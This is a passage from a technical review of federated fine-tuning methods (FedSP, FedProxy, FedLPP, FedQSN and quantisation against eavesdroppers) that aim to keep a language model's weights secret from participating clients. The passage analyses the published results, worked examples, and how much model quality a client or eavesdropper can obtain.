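Without the server's training on labelled data, FedSP's output had almost nothing in common with the reference texts, while removing the clients' training raised the score by about three points. The three versions of FedSP ranked in the same order on four other measures of text quality. On these datasets, all of the improvement came from the server's own labelled data and the clients' contribution made the result slightly worse, so an owner with such data would have done better to train alone.

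Dong and colleagues never removed either side's training, so their results don't settle the matter. Each of their three ablations changed the clients' models or training, and each lowered the score below that of the untuned model. This shows that bad prompts from clients can do harm, and that distillation, layer sharing and alternating training limit the harm, but it doesn't show that good prompts from clients help. Testing that requires a comparison with a server that trains the prompts by itself, which Zhu and colleagues made but Dong and colleagues did not.

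Zhu and colleagues' test also has limits. They were evaluating a rival method, and they used text generation, where errors build up from word to word. Dong and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, on which clients might contribute more. But Zhu and colleagues did search for good FedSP settings, including auxiliary models with four and eight layers, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the fall from 26 to almost zero.

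Dong and colleagues did not test whether a client could extract the model. A thief could do little with one distilled layer out of 48. The soft prompts are more exposed, since every participating client receives them in full. If the owner's model is a public base model and only the trained prompts are secret, a client can attach the prompts to its own copy of the base model and have the same model as the owner. FedSP therefore protects only an owner whose underlying model is secret.

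### FedProxy: removing the layers that change least

*FedProxy*, published in April 2026, does almost the opposite. It gives clients a large part of the model, lets them train all of that part, and writes the result back into the original.

The server first decides which layers to leave out, using a score called Block Influence ("block" here means a transformer layer). Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *ShortGPT*, a paper on making language models smaller. The score for layer $i$ is

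$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,t}\left[\frac{X_{i,t}^{\top} X_{i+1,t}}{\|X_{i,t}\|\,\|X_{i+1,t}\|}\right]$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is the list of numbers that enters the layer for the $t$-th word or word fragment, and $X_{i+1,t}$ is the list that comes out. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, and the score averages over many pieces of text. Suppose (3, 4) goes into a layer. If (4, 4) comes out, the cosine is 28 / (5 × 5.66), or 0.99, and the score is 0.01. If (5, 0) comes out, the cosine is 15 / 25 and the score is 0.4. A layer that merely doubled its input would score zero, because the direction would be the same.

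Many layers score close to zero. Men and colleagues attribute this to each layer adding to its input instead of replacing it, so the running total grows with depth and later additions change it less. When they removed the nine lowest-scoring of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers (21 to 29, counting from zero), the model's average score over 13 tests fell from 47.8 to 41.2. Its score fell by less than two points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but from 19.4 to 0.7 on XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of articles.

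In FedProxy, the server computes the scores on public instructions, removes the lowest-scoring layers until it reaches the chosen compression, and sends the rest to every client. The clients train LoRA adapters on all the remaining layers. For LLaMA2-7B at 50% compression, the adapters have about 38 million trainable parameters, four times as many as in FedOT.

For each weight, the server adds up the clients' increases and decreases separately. If one total clearly exceeds the other, the server averages only the changes in that direction. Otherwise, it leaves the weight unchanged. For example, if three clients with equal influence change a weight by +0.03, +0.01 and −0.02, the server raises it by 0.02, while a plain average would raise it by 0.007. The server also gives more influence to clients whose updates resemble the others', and discards more of the small changes from clients whose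 updates differ.

After training, the owner copies the trained layers over the matching layers of the full model and puts the removed layers back in their old positions, unchanged. This requires no further training, and the finished model runs no slower than the original.

### Results against offsite-tuning

The main experiments use LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about 7 billion weights each. In the simpler setting, four clients each hold part of the same dataset. The table shows average percentage accuracy on eight tests, four on question answering and four from GLUE. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. All scores are for the owner's full model with the clients' training added.

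| Method | LLaMA2, 30% removed | LLaMA2, 50% removed | Mistral, 30% removed | Mistral, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning | 52.3 | 51.2 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| FedOT | 53.6 | 53.0 | 72.0 | 67.8 |
| FedBiOT | 56.7 | 55.4 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| FedProxy | 74.7 | 69.9 | 78.3 | 75.7 |

Before tuning, LLaMA2 scored 50.5 and Mistral 66.5. Fine-tuning with all the data in one place raised these scores to 77.2 and 80.1. FedProxy achieved most of that improvement even with half the layers removed, while the offsite-tuning methods added only a few points. When 70% of LLaMA2's layers were removed, FedProxy's score fell to 56.7.

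FedProxy did about equally well in a harder setting where eight clients each had a different dataset. The elaborate merging contributed little to this result. At 50% compression, plain averaging scored 68.1 with LLaMA2 and 74.4 with Mistral, compared with 69.8 and 76.1 for the full method. With LLaMA2, plain averaging did slightly better on the question-answering tests.

More of the advantage seems to come from training every layer the clients hold and returning all of them to the full model. *FedProxy* reports that letting FedOT's clients train the emulator as well as the adapter hardly helped, and concludes that its design is better than offsite-tuning for reasons beyond the number of trained weights. But it does not say whether the trained emulator layers were returned to the owner's model. If they were not, most of what the clients learned was lost, and the comparison is weak evidence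 about the design.

### What FedProxy's clients keep

FedProxy's clients receive exact copies of the owner's layers, half of them at 50% compression and more than two thirds at 30%. The owner later puts the trained layers straight into the full model, so a client that receives the final merged proxy has every weight that training changed. Only the removed layers stay secret, and these are the ones the server rated least influential, a choice that helps training but weakens confidentiality.

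One advantage is that every client gets the same layers in every round, so clients learn nothing more about the removed layers by colluding or by saving every version.

*FedProxy* claims only to reduce the owner's direct exposure and offers no formal guarantee. Its evidence is that the proxy is weak before training. But the clients then train it, and the paper also gives the scores after training, here for 50% compression and four clients:

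| Model | LLaMA2, questions | LLaMA2, GLUE | Mistral, questions | Mistral, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's, before training | 46.0 | 54.9 | 60.2 | 72.9 |
| Proxy, before training | 22.4 | 52.1 | 25.1 | 44.2 |
| Proxy, after training | 42.6 | 86.0 | 47.1 | 85.6 |
| Owner's, after training | 59.4 | 80.4 | 66.9 | 84.5 |

The owner's finished model beats the client's proxy by 17 and 20 points on question answering, but the proxy leads on GLUE, by almost six points with LLaMA2 and one with Mistral. A client interested in tasks like GLUE's would have no reason to pay for the full model, which has twice as many layers and scores lower. One plausible reason is that the trained layers have adapted to working without the others, and putting those back disrupts them.

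The owner can regain a small lead over the proxy on GLUE by leaving the full model unchanged and adjusting its predictions by the difference between the trained and untrained proxies' predictions. This raised LLaMA2's GLUE score from 80.4 to 87.3, just above the proxy's 86.0. However, it lowered the question-answering score by almost three points, and the owner must run both proxies alongside the full model for every answer.

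These scores apply to a client that does only the training it was asked to do. *FedProxy* includes no extraction test in its main text or appendices, so it is unknown how much training would be needed to repair the proxy. An experiment by Men and colleagues gives a rough indication. They replaced the nine layers they had removed from Llama-2-7B with small new networks and retrained the model on 50 billion tokens, about 2.5% of the amount used to train the original. The average score rose from 41.2 to 43.2, recovering roughly 30% of the loss, but the summarisation score reached only 4.9, compared with 19.4 for the original model.

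That is fairly encouraging for an owner, especially one that removes half the layers instead of just over a quarter. But Men and colleagues wanted a small model, so they used substitutes much smaller than the missing layers. A thief could add full-sized substitutes and train them on the owner's answers as well as on public text.

A client could steal the model much more easily if the owner had fine-tuned it from a public base model. The client could fill the gaps with the corresponding public layers, and would lack only the changes that the owner's earlier fine-tuning had made to them. FedProxy's experiments involved no such changes, because they used LLaMA2 and Mistral, which are both public. The owner puts the removed layers back without further training, so a client with the final proxy could download the missing layers and assemble exactly the owner's finished model.

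## Quantisation alone: FedLPP and a defence against eavesdroppers

An owner that starts from a public base model gains nothing by withholding some of that model's layers, because anyone can download them, but it can still hide the adapter it trains on top. Zhu and colleagues designed FedLPP, short for "federated learning with LLM privacy protection", for this case. Each client downloads the base model $W_0$ from the internet, and the server sends only the LoRA matrices $B$ and $A$, with every weight rounded to one of a few values.

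FedLPP protects a LoRA adapter from the client hospitals that help to train it. A new adapter leaves the model unchanged, so it has no value until the hospitals train it on their records. The owner wants each hospital to improve the adapter without being able to take what the others contributed.

### Rounding the adapter

The server rounds the weights to a fixed list of numbers between −1 and 1. The two-bit list is −1, 0, 0.33 and 1. The three-bit list is −1, −0.47, −0.21, 0, 0.16, 0.33, 0.56 and 1. The numbers are closer together near zero because most weights in a neural network are small. A third list, −1, 0 and 1, is called "one-bit", although storing a choice among three values takes more than one bit.

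In each block of 256 consecutive weights, $z$ is the one with the largest absolute value, and the server replaces every weight $x$ with

$$\tilde{x} = z \cdot v\!\left(\frac{x}{z}\right)$$

where $v$ picks the nearest number on the list. Take a block of only four weights, (0.8, 0.3, −0.5, 0.05). Here $z$ is 0.8, and dividing by it gives (1, 0.375, −0.625, 0.0625). The nearest numbers on the two-bit list are 1, 0.33, −1 and 0. Multiplying by 0.8 again gives the client (0.8, 0.264, −0.8, 0). The other two lists treat the same block as follows:

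| True weight | One bit | Two bits | Three bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.376 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-bit list is lopsided, with nothing between −1 and 0, so in this block a negative weight becomes either zero or −0.8. Zhu and colleagues chose their lists assuming that weights follow a bell curve. If they do, the largest of 256 weights is typically about three standard deviations from zero, and the client would see about 87% of the weights as zeros with one bit, 62% with two and 22% with three. Trained LoRA matrices may not follow a bell curve closely, but the steep fall between two bits and three helps explain the results below.

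Rounding also shrinks the download. A block of 256 weights takes 8,192 bits at the usual 32 bits per weight. At two bits per weight, plus a 32-bit value for $z$, it takes 544 bits, about a fifteenth as much.

The client adds the rounded matrices to the base model, trains them on its own records at full precision, and returns only the change. The server adds the average change to the true matrices, which it has kept:

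$$X^{t+1} = X^t + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\Delta\tilde{X}_i^t$$

Here $X$ is either $B$ or $A$, and $\Delta\tilde{X}_i^t$ is the change that client $i$ made to its rounded copy in round $t$. Suppose a single hospital trains the block above and moves 0.264 to 0.284. It returns +0.02, and the server raises the true weight from 0.3 to 0.32. If 0.8 is still the largest weight in the block, the server rounds 0.32 to 0.264 in the next round, so the hospital receives the same value as before. The value it receives will not change until the true weight passes 0.532, where 0.8 becomes the nearest available value.

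Because the server needs only the sum of the changes, FedLPP also works with secure aggregation.

### Whether the clients' corrections still help

The method's weakness is that each client computes its correction for a rounded adapter, which differs from the owner's. Zhu and colleagues argue that the correction is still a good estimate because rounding never reverses the sign of a weight. Preserving signs is not enough in general, but LoRA's structure gives their argument some support that they do not state explicitly.

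Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix $W_0 + BA$. The gradients for the two LoRA matrices are then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial B} = G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A} = B^{\top} G$$

The gradient for each weight in $B$ is therefore a sum of entries of $G$, each multiplied by a weight from $A$. As long as $G$ stays the same, rounding $A$ changes the size of these terms and sets some of them to zero, but never changes their signs.

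Suppose $A$ has a single row, the block (0.8, 0.3, −0.5, 0.05), and the matching row of $G$ is (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). With the true weights, the gradient for one weight in $B$ is 0.16 + 0.03 − 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.145. With the two-bit weights, it is 0.16 + 0.026 − 0.08 + 0 = 0.106, which is about a quarter too small but has the correct sign.

The total can still change sign when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If the row of $G$ is (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), the true gradient is 0.015 and the two-bit gradient is −0.054. $G$ also changes, because the client computes it by running the rounded model, whose errors differ from those of the owner's model.

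Errors can also build up over many rounds. Suppose the true weight again starts at 0.3, the best value on a hospital's records is 0.35, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-0.35)^2$ and the learning rate is 0.1. The hospital sees 0.264, which is too low, so it asks for a rise of 0.0086. After six rounds the server's weight has reached 0.35, but the hospital still sees 0.264 and keeps asking for the same rise until the server's weight passes 0.532 after 27 rounds. The hospital then sees 0.8 and asks for a fall. From then on the server's weight moves between roughly 0.49 and 0.53 and never settles at 0.35.

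In a real adapter the other weights also shift and can make up for some of this, so the drift need not do much harm. But they adjust to the rounded model, because that is the one the clients run. Engineers use almost the same procedure, called quantisation-aware training, to obtain a model that works well after rounding. They keep precise weights in the background and compute the corrections with rounded ones. According to Ikram and colleagues, rounding a model only after training typically loses somewhat more accuracy than this, especially at very low bit widths. FedLPP differs in that it rounds once per training round, not at every step. Even so, an owner who wants rounding to degrade the client's copy is using a training method close to the one engineers use to prevent that degradation.

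### What FedLPP costs and what clients receive

Zhu and colleagues tested FedLPP on two small language models from 2019, GPT-2 Medium and GPT2-XL, with 100 rounds of training. They used four text-generation datasets. In E2E, the model turns tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. ViGGO and DART involve the same task for video-game dialogue and for general subjects, and DialogSum involves summarising conversations. The number of clients ranged from five, all taking part in every round, to 50, with five taking part in each round.

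They scored the output with BLEU and four other measures of its similarity to reference texts. NIST gives more credit for matching rare word sequences, METEOR accepts synonyms, ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words in common, and CIDEr favours informative words. Higher is better on all five. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Model | BLEU | NIST | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
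|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLPP, global model | 34.60 | 6.06 | 31.43 | 51.32 | 1.70 |
| FedLPP, proxy model | 32.46 | 5.12 | 29.72 | 50.31 | 1.52 |
| FedAvg with LoRA, no protection | 36.04 | 6.58 | 33.64 | 53.01 | 1.90 |

The clients' corrections were clearly useful. The global model came within 1.44 BLEU points of ordinary federated training, even though the server, unlike FedSP's, had no labelled data of its own to make up for bad corrections.

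The protection is less impressive. The proxy has 94% of the global model's BLEU score and scores six points higher than the model FedSP's owner ends up with. Zhu and colleagues do not give a score for the untuned base model, so we cannot tell exactly how much of the benefit of training reaches the client. An untuned GPT-2 has never learned to turn these tables into sentences and would probably score far lower than either model, in which case the client receives most of the benefit.

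### How the gap depends on the bit width

Zhu and colleagues count the owner's model as protected only if it beats the best proxy on all five measures, which is a stricter test than comparing averages. They ran this test at three bit widths with GPT-2 Medium on E2E, where 25 clients shared about 42,000 training examples. The table shows METEOR multiplied by 100 to match the table above.

| Setting | Model | BLEU | NIST | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
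|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | Global | 51.81 | 6.66 | 33 | 60.30 | 1.29 |
| One bit | Proxy | 51.54 | 6.15 | 33 | 59.94 | 1.24 |
| Two bits | Global | 54.93 | 7.70 | 37 | 61.65 | 1.40 |
| Two bits | Proxy | 52.05 | 6.23 | 35 | 60.75 | 1.22 |
| Three bits | Global | 54.62 | 7.71 | 41 | 62.33 | 1.45 |
| Three bits | Proxy | 54.97 | 7.74 | 38 | 61.65 | 1.42 |
| No protection | Global | 54.88 | 7.71 | 41 | 63.24 | 1.50 |

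At three bits the proxy beat the global model on BLEU and NIST, so the protection failed by the authors' own test. They suggest that such mild rounding may remove noise from the global model. The clients may also have been improving the rounded model all along, as in quantisation-aware training. The differences of 0.35 and 0.03 points are small and reported without margins of error, so they could also be chance. Even so, a client with a three-bit copy has little reason to want the original.

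Rounding to one bit, the coarsest setting, leaves a BLEU gap of only 0.27 points between the owner's model and the client's copy, compared with 2.88 at two bits. Going from two bits to one lowered the client's score by half a point but the owner's by more than three, because the corrections had become so poor. The gap can therefore narrow either because the client's copy is better or because the owner's model is worse, and an owner has to look at both scores to know which has happened. On METEOR the one-bit models tie at the precision reported, so it is unclear whether this setting passes the test, although Zhu and colleagues mark it as protected.

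The FedLPP paper recommends two bits. At that setting, the global model matches one trained without protection on BLEU and NIST but scores lower on the other three measures. An owner who wants a level of quantisation between whole numbers of bits could change the block size or use a list of values whose length is not a power of two. A larger block would usually have a larger maximum, so more of the other weights would round to zero.

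The gap also depends on how many clients there are and how often they take part. When Zhu and colleagues divided E2E among only five clients, all of which trained in every round, the global model scored 54.75 on BLEU and the proxy 53.42. The gap of 1.33 points is less than half the gap with 25 clients, and on NIST the gap shrinks from 1.47 to 0.12. This setup fits the medical example fairly well, since a handful of institutions always take part, so a company working with hospitals should expect the weaker protection.

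A larger model made little difference. With GPT2-XL and 25 clients, the BLEU gap was 3.23 points, slightly wider than for GPT-2 Medium, but the owner's score also fell further, from 55.52 without protection to 54.81. Results from two models this old are weak evidence of what would happen with a current one.

### What the gap leaves out

Zhu and colleagues rightly argue that the owner keeps an advantage over its clients as long as none of them obtains the best model, but the advantage has to be large enough to matter. If a company sells a tool that drafts discharge letters, a hospital with a free copy that scores two BLEU points lower might never notice the difference, because BLEU counts shared word sequences and good letters can be worded in many ways. A rival selling to the same hospitals might not care either. The gap matters more when customers can see the extra errors and pay to avoid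 them.

The test also scores the rounded adapter as the server sends it, but FedLPP's protocol requires a client to train that adapter at full precision on its own records in every round. Zhu and colleagues do not report how well the model works on the client's machine after this training. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, scored the offsite-tuning emulator after the data holder had tuned it. A fair version of FedLPP's test would also score the model after the client had trained it, and would let the client keep training until its score on held-out records stopped improving.

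Zhu and colleagues do not compare the proxy with an adapter that a client could train on the public base model without joining. The gap therefore shows how far the client is behind the owner, but not how much it gained by taking part. With five clients on E2E, each would have about 8,400 examples, which may be plenty for writing short restaurant descriptions. If an adapter trained on those alone scored 53, a proxy that scores 53.42 would have given away almost nothing, but if the adapter scored 40, the proxy would have given away a great deal.

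FedLPP's case for confidentiality therefore depends on how well the proxies score when nobody has tried to improve them. Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains the proxy further or combines proxies from different rounds.

### Hiding the model from someone listening in

Quantisation seems to work much better against a thief outside the training. Chakrabarti and Maity (2026), in *Securing Model Weights Against Eavesdropping Adversaries in Federated Learning Using Quantization*, use it to stop a passive eavesdropper, who intercepts transmissions and tries to reconstruct the model without tampering with anything. They describe their method as the first to use dynamic uniform quantisation to defend the model itself.

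Without any defence, an eavesdropper learns the whole model if clients upload full models, but less if they upload only increments. Suppose that one of the server's weights is 0.50 and a client trains it to 0.56. A full upload reveals the 0.56. An increment reveals only the change of 0.06, and the eavesdropper does not know the starting value to add it to. If it guesses that the weight started at zero, its estimate will still be wrong by 0.50 after any number of rounds, even if it intercepts every upload and adds up the increments perfectly.

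In their earlier paper, Maity and Chakrabarti examined how the protection varies with the probability that the server picks a given client, the way the server combines updates, and the eavesdropper's capabilities. They also compared their results with differential privacy, which adds random noise to updates to protect people's records, and stressed the limitations of differential privacy as a way to hide a model.

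The protection that increments give depends entirely on the secrecy of the starting point. If the server simply adds the averaged increments to its model, then after $T$ rounds the model is

$$w_T = w_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_{t,k}$$

where $\Delta_{t,k}$ is the increment from client $k$ in round $t$. A listener who intercepts all the increments and knows how many records each client has can calculate everything in this sum except $w_0$. When the owner starts from a public base model, as many do, $w_0$ is on the internet. The uploads then reveal the finished model exactly, unless the clients round them or disguise them in some other way.

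### Dynamic quantisation and clipping

Uniform quantisation uses evenly spaced values, unlike FedLPP's lists. In the common "dynamic range" form that Ikram and colleagues describe, the sender sets the spacing from the largest and smallest weights it finds:

$$s = \frac{\max(W) - \min(W)}{2^b - 1}, \qquad \hat{W} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{W}{s}\right)$$

where $b$ is the number of bits. With two bits, the weights (0.9, 0.3, −0.6, 0.1) have a spacing of 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 and become (1.0, 0.5, −0.5, 0). At eight bits, the usual choice for saving storage, Ikram and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at close to nothing, so rounding of that sort would not hide a model from anyone. A defence needs far fewer bits.

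With so few values available, the choice of range matters a lot. Clipping sets limits and moves any weight outside them to the nearest limit, so that a few unusually large weights don't stretch the range. If the limits in the example are −0.3 and 0.6, the spacing falls to 0.3 and the weights become (0.6, 0.3, −0.3, 0). The weight of 0.3 is now exact, but 0.9 has shrunk by a third and −0.6 by half. Wider limits would preserve large weights better, but the wider spacing would lose more information about small ones.

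An adaptive rule changes the limits during training. *Distributed Inference with Sparse and Quantized Communication* (2020) gives an example from a related problem, in which a network of agents exchange rounded beliefs about which of several hypotheses is true. Each agent's range runs from zero to the last value it sent. As its belief in a false hypothesis shrinks, so does the range, and the same few bits describe the belief more finely. The paper also cites a case in which the agents reached the truth with 12 bits per hypothesis but a false conclusion with eight, so fixed rounding can lead to wrong results as well as slow learning. Chakrabarti and Maity combine their own adaptive clipping rule with low-bit rounding, aiming to hide the weights while keeping training effective.

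They prove that this gives persistent, non-zero protection whether clients send full models or increments. Without quantisation, sending full models gives zero protection. But non-zero protection does not guarantee that the eavesdropper's copy will perform badly. FedLPP's three-bit proxy also differed from the global model, yet it had the higher BLEU score.

The experiments are therefore better evidence about theft than the guarantee is. Chakrabarti and Maity tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories of photographs, with up to 1,000 clients whose data differed. The listener's accuracy fell nearly to that of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The global model stayed within 4% of the accuracy it reached without quantisation. The defence is also meant to hold against a listener with a "warm" start, who begins with a reasonable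 guess at the model. If the owner builds on a public base model, every listener has at least that good a starting point.

### Why the same defence does not stop a client

The server can build a good model from uploads that are almost useless to a listener, so it must have information that the listener lacks. If clients send increments, the server has the model to which they apply. If the listener can hear only one client, the server also has all the other clients' uploads, and averaging them can cancel part of the rounding error. Suppose three clients have trained a weight to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30, and each rounds it to the nearer of 0 and 0.4. The server receives 0, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.27, not far from the true average of 0.22, while a listener on the first client's connection gets 0.

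An eavesdropper who started with the same model as the server, knew the rounding rule and intercepted every upload could repeat the server's calculation and get the same result. Low-bit uploads protect the model only to the extent that the eavesdropper lacks some of this information. Ordinary transport encryption hides the contents of every upload from a passive eavesdropper without reducing accuracy, so an owner who can rely on it has little need to accept an accuracy loss of as much as 4%. Quantisation is more attractive as a second line of defence, or where clients already round their uploads to save bandwidth.

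A client is in a far better position than any eavesdropper because the server sends it a model to train at the beginning of each round, so it does not have to guess the starting point. If that model is at full precision, rounding the uploads does not affect what the client can keep. The large gap between the server and an eavesdropper is therefore not evidence of a similar gap between the server and a client such as a hospital.

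The server could also round the model before sending it, but the clients would then need a rounded model that still gave useful corrections. FedLPP does this with its adapter, and the resulting proxy was only a few BLEU points behind the original. Rounding further is difficult, since in FedLPP's one-bit setting the owner's model lost more quality than the client's. The owner can, however, make an eavesdropper's copy as bad as they like, because nobody has to train it.

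Besides rounding every weight more coarsely, the server can weaken a client's copy by leaving some weights out. In FedQSN, Xu and colleagues mask part of the model at random and quantise the rest.

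## FedQSN: random masking combined with quantisation

FedLPP protects only an adapter. FedQSN, which mostly the same group at Fudan University published a year later, also protects the rest of the model. Xu and colleagues apply it to every attention and feed-forward matrix, which together hold most of a language model's weights. Like FedLPP, it works with secure aggregation and needs no labelled data on the server.

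### How a training run works

Before training starts, the server draws a random server mask, which hides a share $p_1$ of the columns from every client for the whole run. Each round then has four steps:

1. The server picks some clients and draws a new client mask for each of them, which hides a share $p_2$ of the remaining columns.
2. It scales up the surviving columns, rounds them in blocks of 256 weights and sends the result to the client.
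3. The client trains this proxy on its own records and returns the change in each weight.
4. The server averages the changes, weighting them as in FedAvg, and adds the average to its own precise copy of the model.

After the last round, the server restores the columns under the server mask to their original values. Xu and colleagues call this a "logical AND" of the trained and original models, but it only fills the gaps in the trained model with values from the original.

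In most experiments $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 0.1, so a client misses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the columns in any round. The server mask guards against collusion, while the client masks make each client train a different part of the network. Over many rounds the clients train every column outside the server mask, but the columns under it are never trained.

The scaling by $1/(1-p)$ comes from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and amplifies the others.

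If one row of a weight matrix is (0.40, −0.10, 0.20, 0.30) and a single mask with $p = 0.1$ hides the third column, dividing the other weights by 0.9 gives (0.444, −0.111, 0, 0.333). If these four weights form a block, its largest value is 0.444. Two bits then allow only the values −0.444, 0 and 0.444, while four bits allow 15 values, spaced 0.444 / 7 = 0.063 apart.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 (hidden) | Column 4 |
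|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's weight | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After masking and scaling | 0.444 | −0.111 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Client's copy at two bits | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| Client's copy at four bits | 0.444 | −0.127 | 0 | 0.317 |

At two bits, the client receives zero for both the masked weight in this row and the one rounded to zero, and 0.444 for two different weights. At four bits, the client receives values for all three unmasked weights that are within 15% of their scaled values. In a block of 256 normally distributed weights, rounding alone would turn about 87% to zero at two bits, 38% at three and 17% at four.

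The client masks also slow training slightly. Suppose five clients have equal amounts of data, one of them cannot see column 2, and the other four each raise a weight in that column by 0.02. The server still divides the total by five, so the weight rises by only 0.016. The server could correct for this because it drew the masks, but the published formula includes no such correction.

At the start, the server enlarged the remaining columns by a ninth to make up for the hidden ones. If it restores the hidden columns without undoing this, a layer's output will be about 10% too large. Xu and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. The restored columns also return to a network that has adapted to working without them. The same is true of FedProxy's removed layers, but those are a much larger part of the model.

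The pseudocode describes a different procedure from the text. In the pseudocode, the server picks its clients once and replaces its own weights with the average of their trained proxies, so it would lose its precise copy after one round. When averaging, the server also divides by the number of records held by all clients, not just the chosen ones. If it chose five of 25 clients with equal numbers of records, this would shrink every weight to a fifth of its proper size in each round. The reported scores fit the text much better, because the owner's model performs far better than the proxies.

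### Results against FedLPP

Most of the experiments use GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million weights, with the same four text-generation datasets and five measures as FedLPP. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Model | BLEU | NIST | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedQSN, global model | 33.91 | 5.52 | 30.70 | 49.27 | 1.61 |
| FedQSN, proxy model | 25.15 | 3.37 | 23.76 | 42.56 | 1.01 |
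| FedQSN, gap | 8.76 | 2.15 | 6.94 | 6.71 | 0.60 |
| FedLPP, gap | 2.14 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.01 | 0.18 |

The BLEU gap between the owner's model and the client's copy is about four times as wide under FedQSN as under FedLPP. The owner's model scores only 0.69 points lower than it does under FedLPP, while the client's copy scores 7.31 points lower. The copy has 74% of the owner's BLEU score, compared with 94% under FedLPP. With FedQSN, the owner's model also outscored the copy on every measure on all four datasets.

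However, the two methods did not get the same amount of training. Xu and colleagues trained for 10 rounds, but their FedLPP scores are identical to those Zhu and colleagues reported for 100 rounds. With more rounds, FedQSN's global model might have caught up with FedLPP's, though the proxy would probably have improved too. Xu and colleagues tried several mask shares between 0.05 and 0.2 and bit widths from one to four, but do not say which settings produced these averages.

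The loss in performance from the protection is also uncertain, because the two papers report different scores for FedAvg, the unprotected model. Xu and colleagues give it a BLEU score of 35.04, which puts FedQSN 1.13 points lower. Zhu and colleagues give 36.04, which would make the gap 2.13. The two sets of FedAvg scores differ by exactly 1.00 on BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L and by exactly 0.10 on CIDEr, and they agree on NIST. Each FedSP and FedLPP score is the same in both papers. A fresh run would be unlikely to produce such round differences, so one set of FedAvg scores probably contains a copying error. If the error is in the later paper, by Xu and colleagues, FedQSN loses nearly twice as many BLEU points as that paper's main table suggests.

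### How many bits to send

Xu and colleagues tested four bit widths on E2E, the restaurant dataset, with both mask shares at 0.1.

| Bits | Global BLEU | Proxy BLEU | Gap | Global METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.90 | 8.29 | 31.61 | 22.35 |
| 2 | 52.14 | 24.74 | 27.40 | 31.38 |
| 3 | 54.18 | 41.56 | 12.62 | 33.41 |
| 4 | 54.98 | 48.18 | 6.80 | 33.70 |
| No protection | 56.40 | – | – | 41.07 |

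The FedQSN paper recommends three or four bits, but two bits offers about as good a trade-off as three. Going from four bits to three lowers the owner's BLEU score by 0.8 points and the client's by 6.6. Going from three to two lowers them by 2.0 and 16.8, so in both cases the client loses about eight times as much as the owner. Only going from two bits to one is clearly a bad trade-off, since it lowers the owner's score by 12.2 points and the client's by 16.5.

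The protection seems to lower the model's score much more on METEOR, which accepts synonyms, than on BLEU. Even at four bits, the owner's model scores 33.70 on METEOR, more than seven points below the unprotected model, but it is only 1.4 points behind on BLEU. An owner whose customers care more about meaning than exact wording should probably worry about that difference.

FedQSN's gap widens steadily as the rounding gets coarser, whereas FedLPP's almost disappeared at its coarsest setting. This is probably because FedLPP's clients always have an intact base model and receive only a damaged adapter, while FedQSN damages the base model too. Damaging the base model makes the proxy much worse, but it is useful protection only if the base model is secret, and all the models in these experiments are public.

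At one bit, the factor $2^{\omega-1}-1$ in the printed rounding formula is zero, so every weight in the rounded matrices would become zero, leaving nothing in them to train. Xu and colleagues nevertheless report one-bit results, so they must have used some other rule.

They may have borrowed the three-value "one-bit" list of Zhu and colleagues. But the printed formula gives the same three values at two bits, so the owner's one-bit and two-bit models would have had the same rounding, and they differ by 12 BLEU points, far too much for two such runs. Perhaps the experiments used FedLPP's lists at the lower bit widths, in which case the two-bit row in the example above would come out the same. The rounding function in the paper's linked code repository would show which values the experiments used.

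### How much the masks contribute

To separate the two parts of the method, Xu and colleagues also ran each without the other. These are BLEU scores on E2E with GPT-2 Medium:

| Mask shares $p_1$, $p_2$ | Bits | Global | Proxy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | no rounding | 56.71 | 55.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | no rounding | 55.39 | 53.72 | 1.67 |
| no masks | 4 | 56.94 | 48.89 | 8.05 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 55.46 | 46.41 | 9.05 |
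| 0.2, 0.2 | 4 | 52.78 | 40.64 | 12.14 |
| no masks | 2 | 54.41 | 32.78 | 21.63 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | 56.20 | 40.02 | 16.18 |

Quantisation provides nearly all of the protection. Two-bit rounding alone left a gap of 21.63 points between the owner's model and the client's copy, thirty times the 0.72 left by masking alone. Xu and colleagues describe masking as giving slightly weaker protection than quantisation, which considerably understates the difference. A client that received a masked but unrounded model would have a copy almost as good as the owner's, even with 19% of the columns missing. With mask shares of 0.2, the client is missing 36% of the columns, and its copy is still less than two points behind.

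FedQSN's masking comes from dropout, which engineers use to train networks that do not depend on any one part. The client masks do something similar by removing different columns in every round. Clients train these masked models, so their corrections favour a model that works well with columns missing. Rounding during training can have a similar effect, as with FedLPP, but two-bit rounding of a whole model does far more damage than ten rounds of training can repair.

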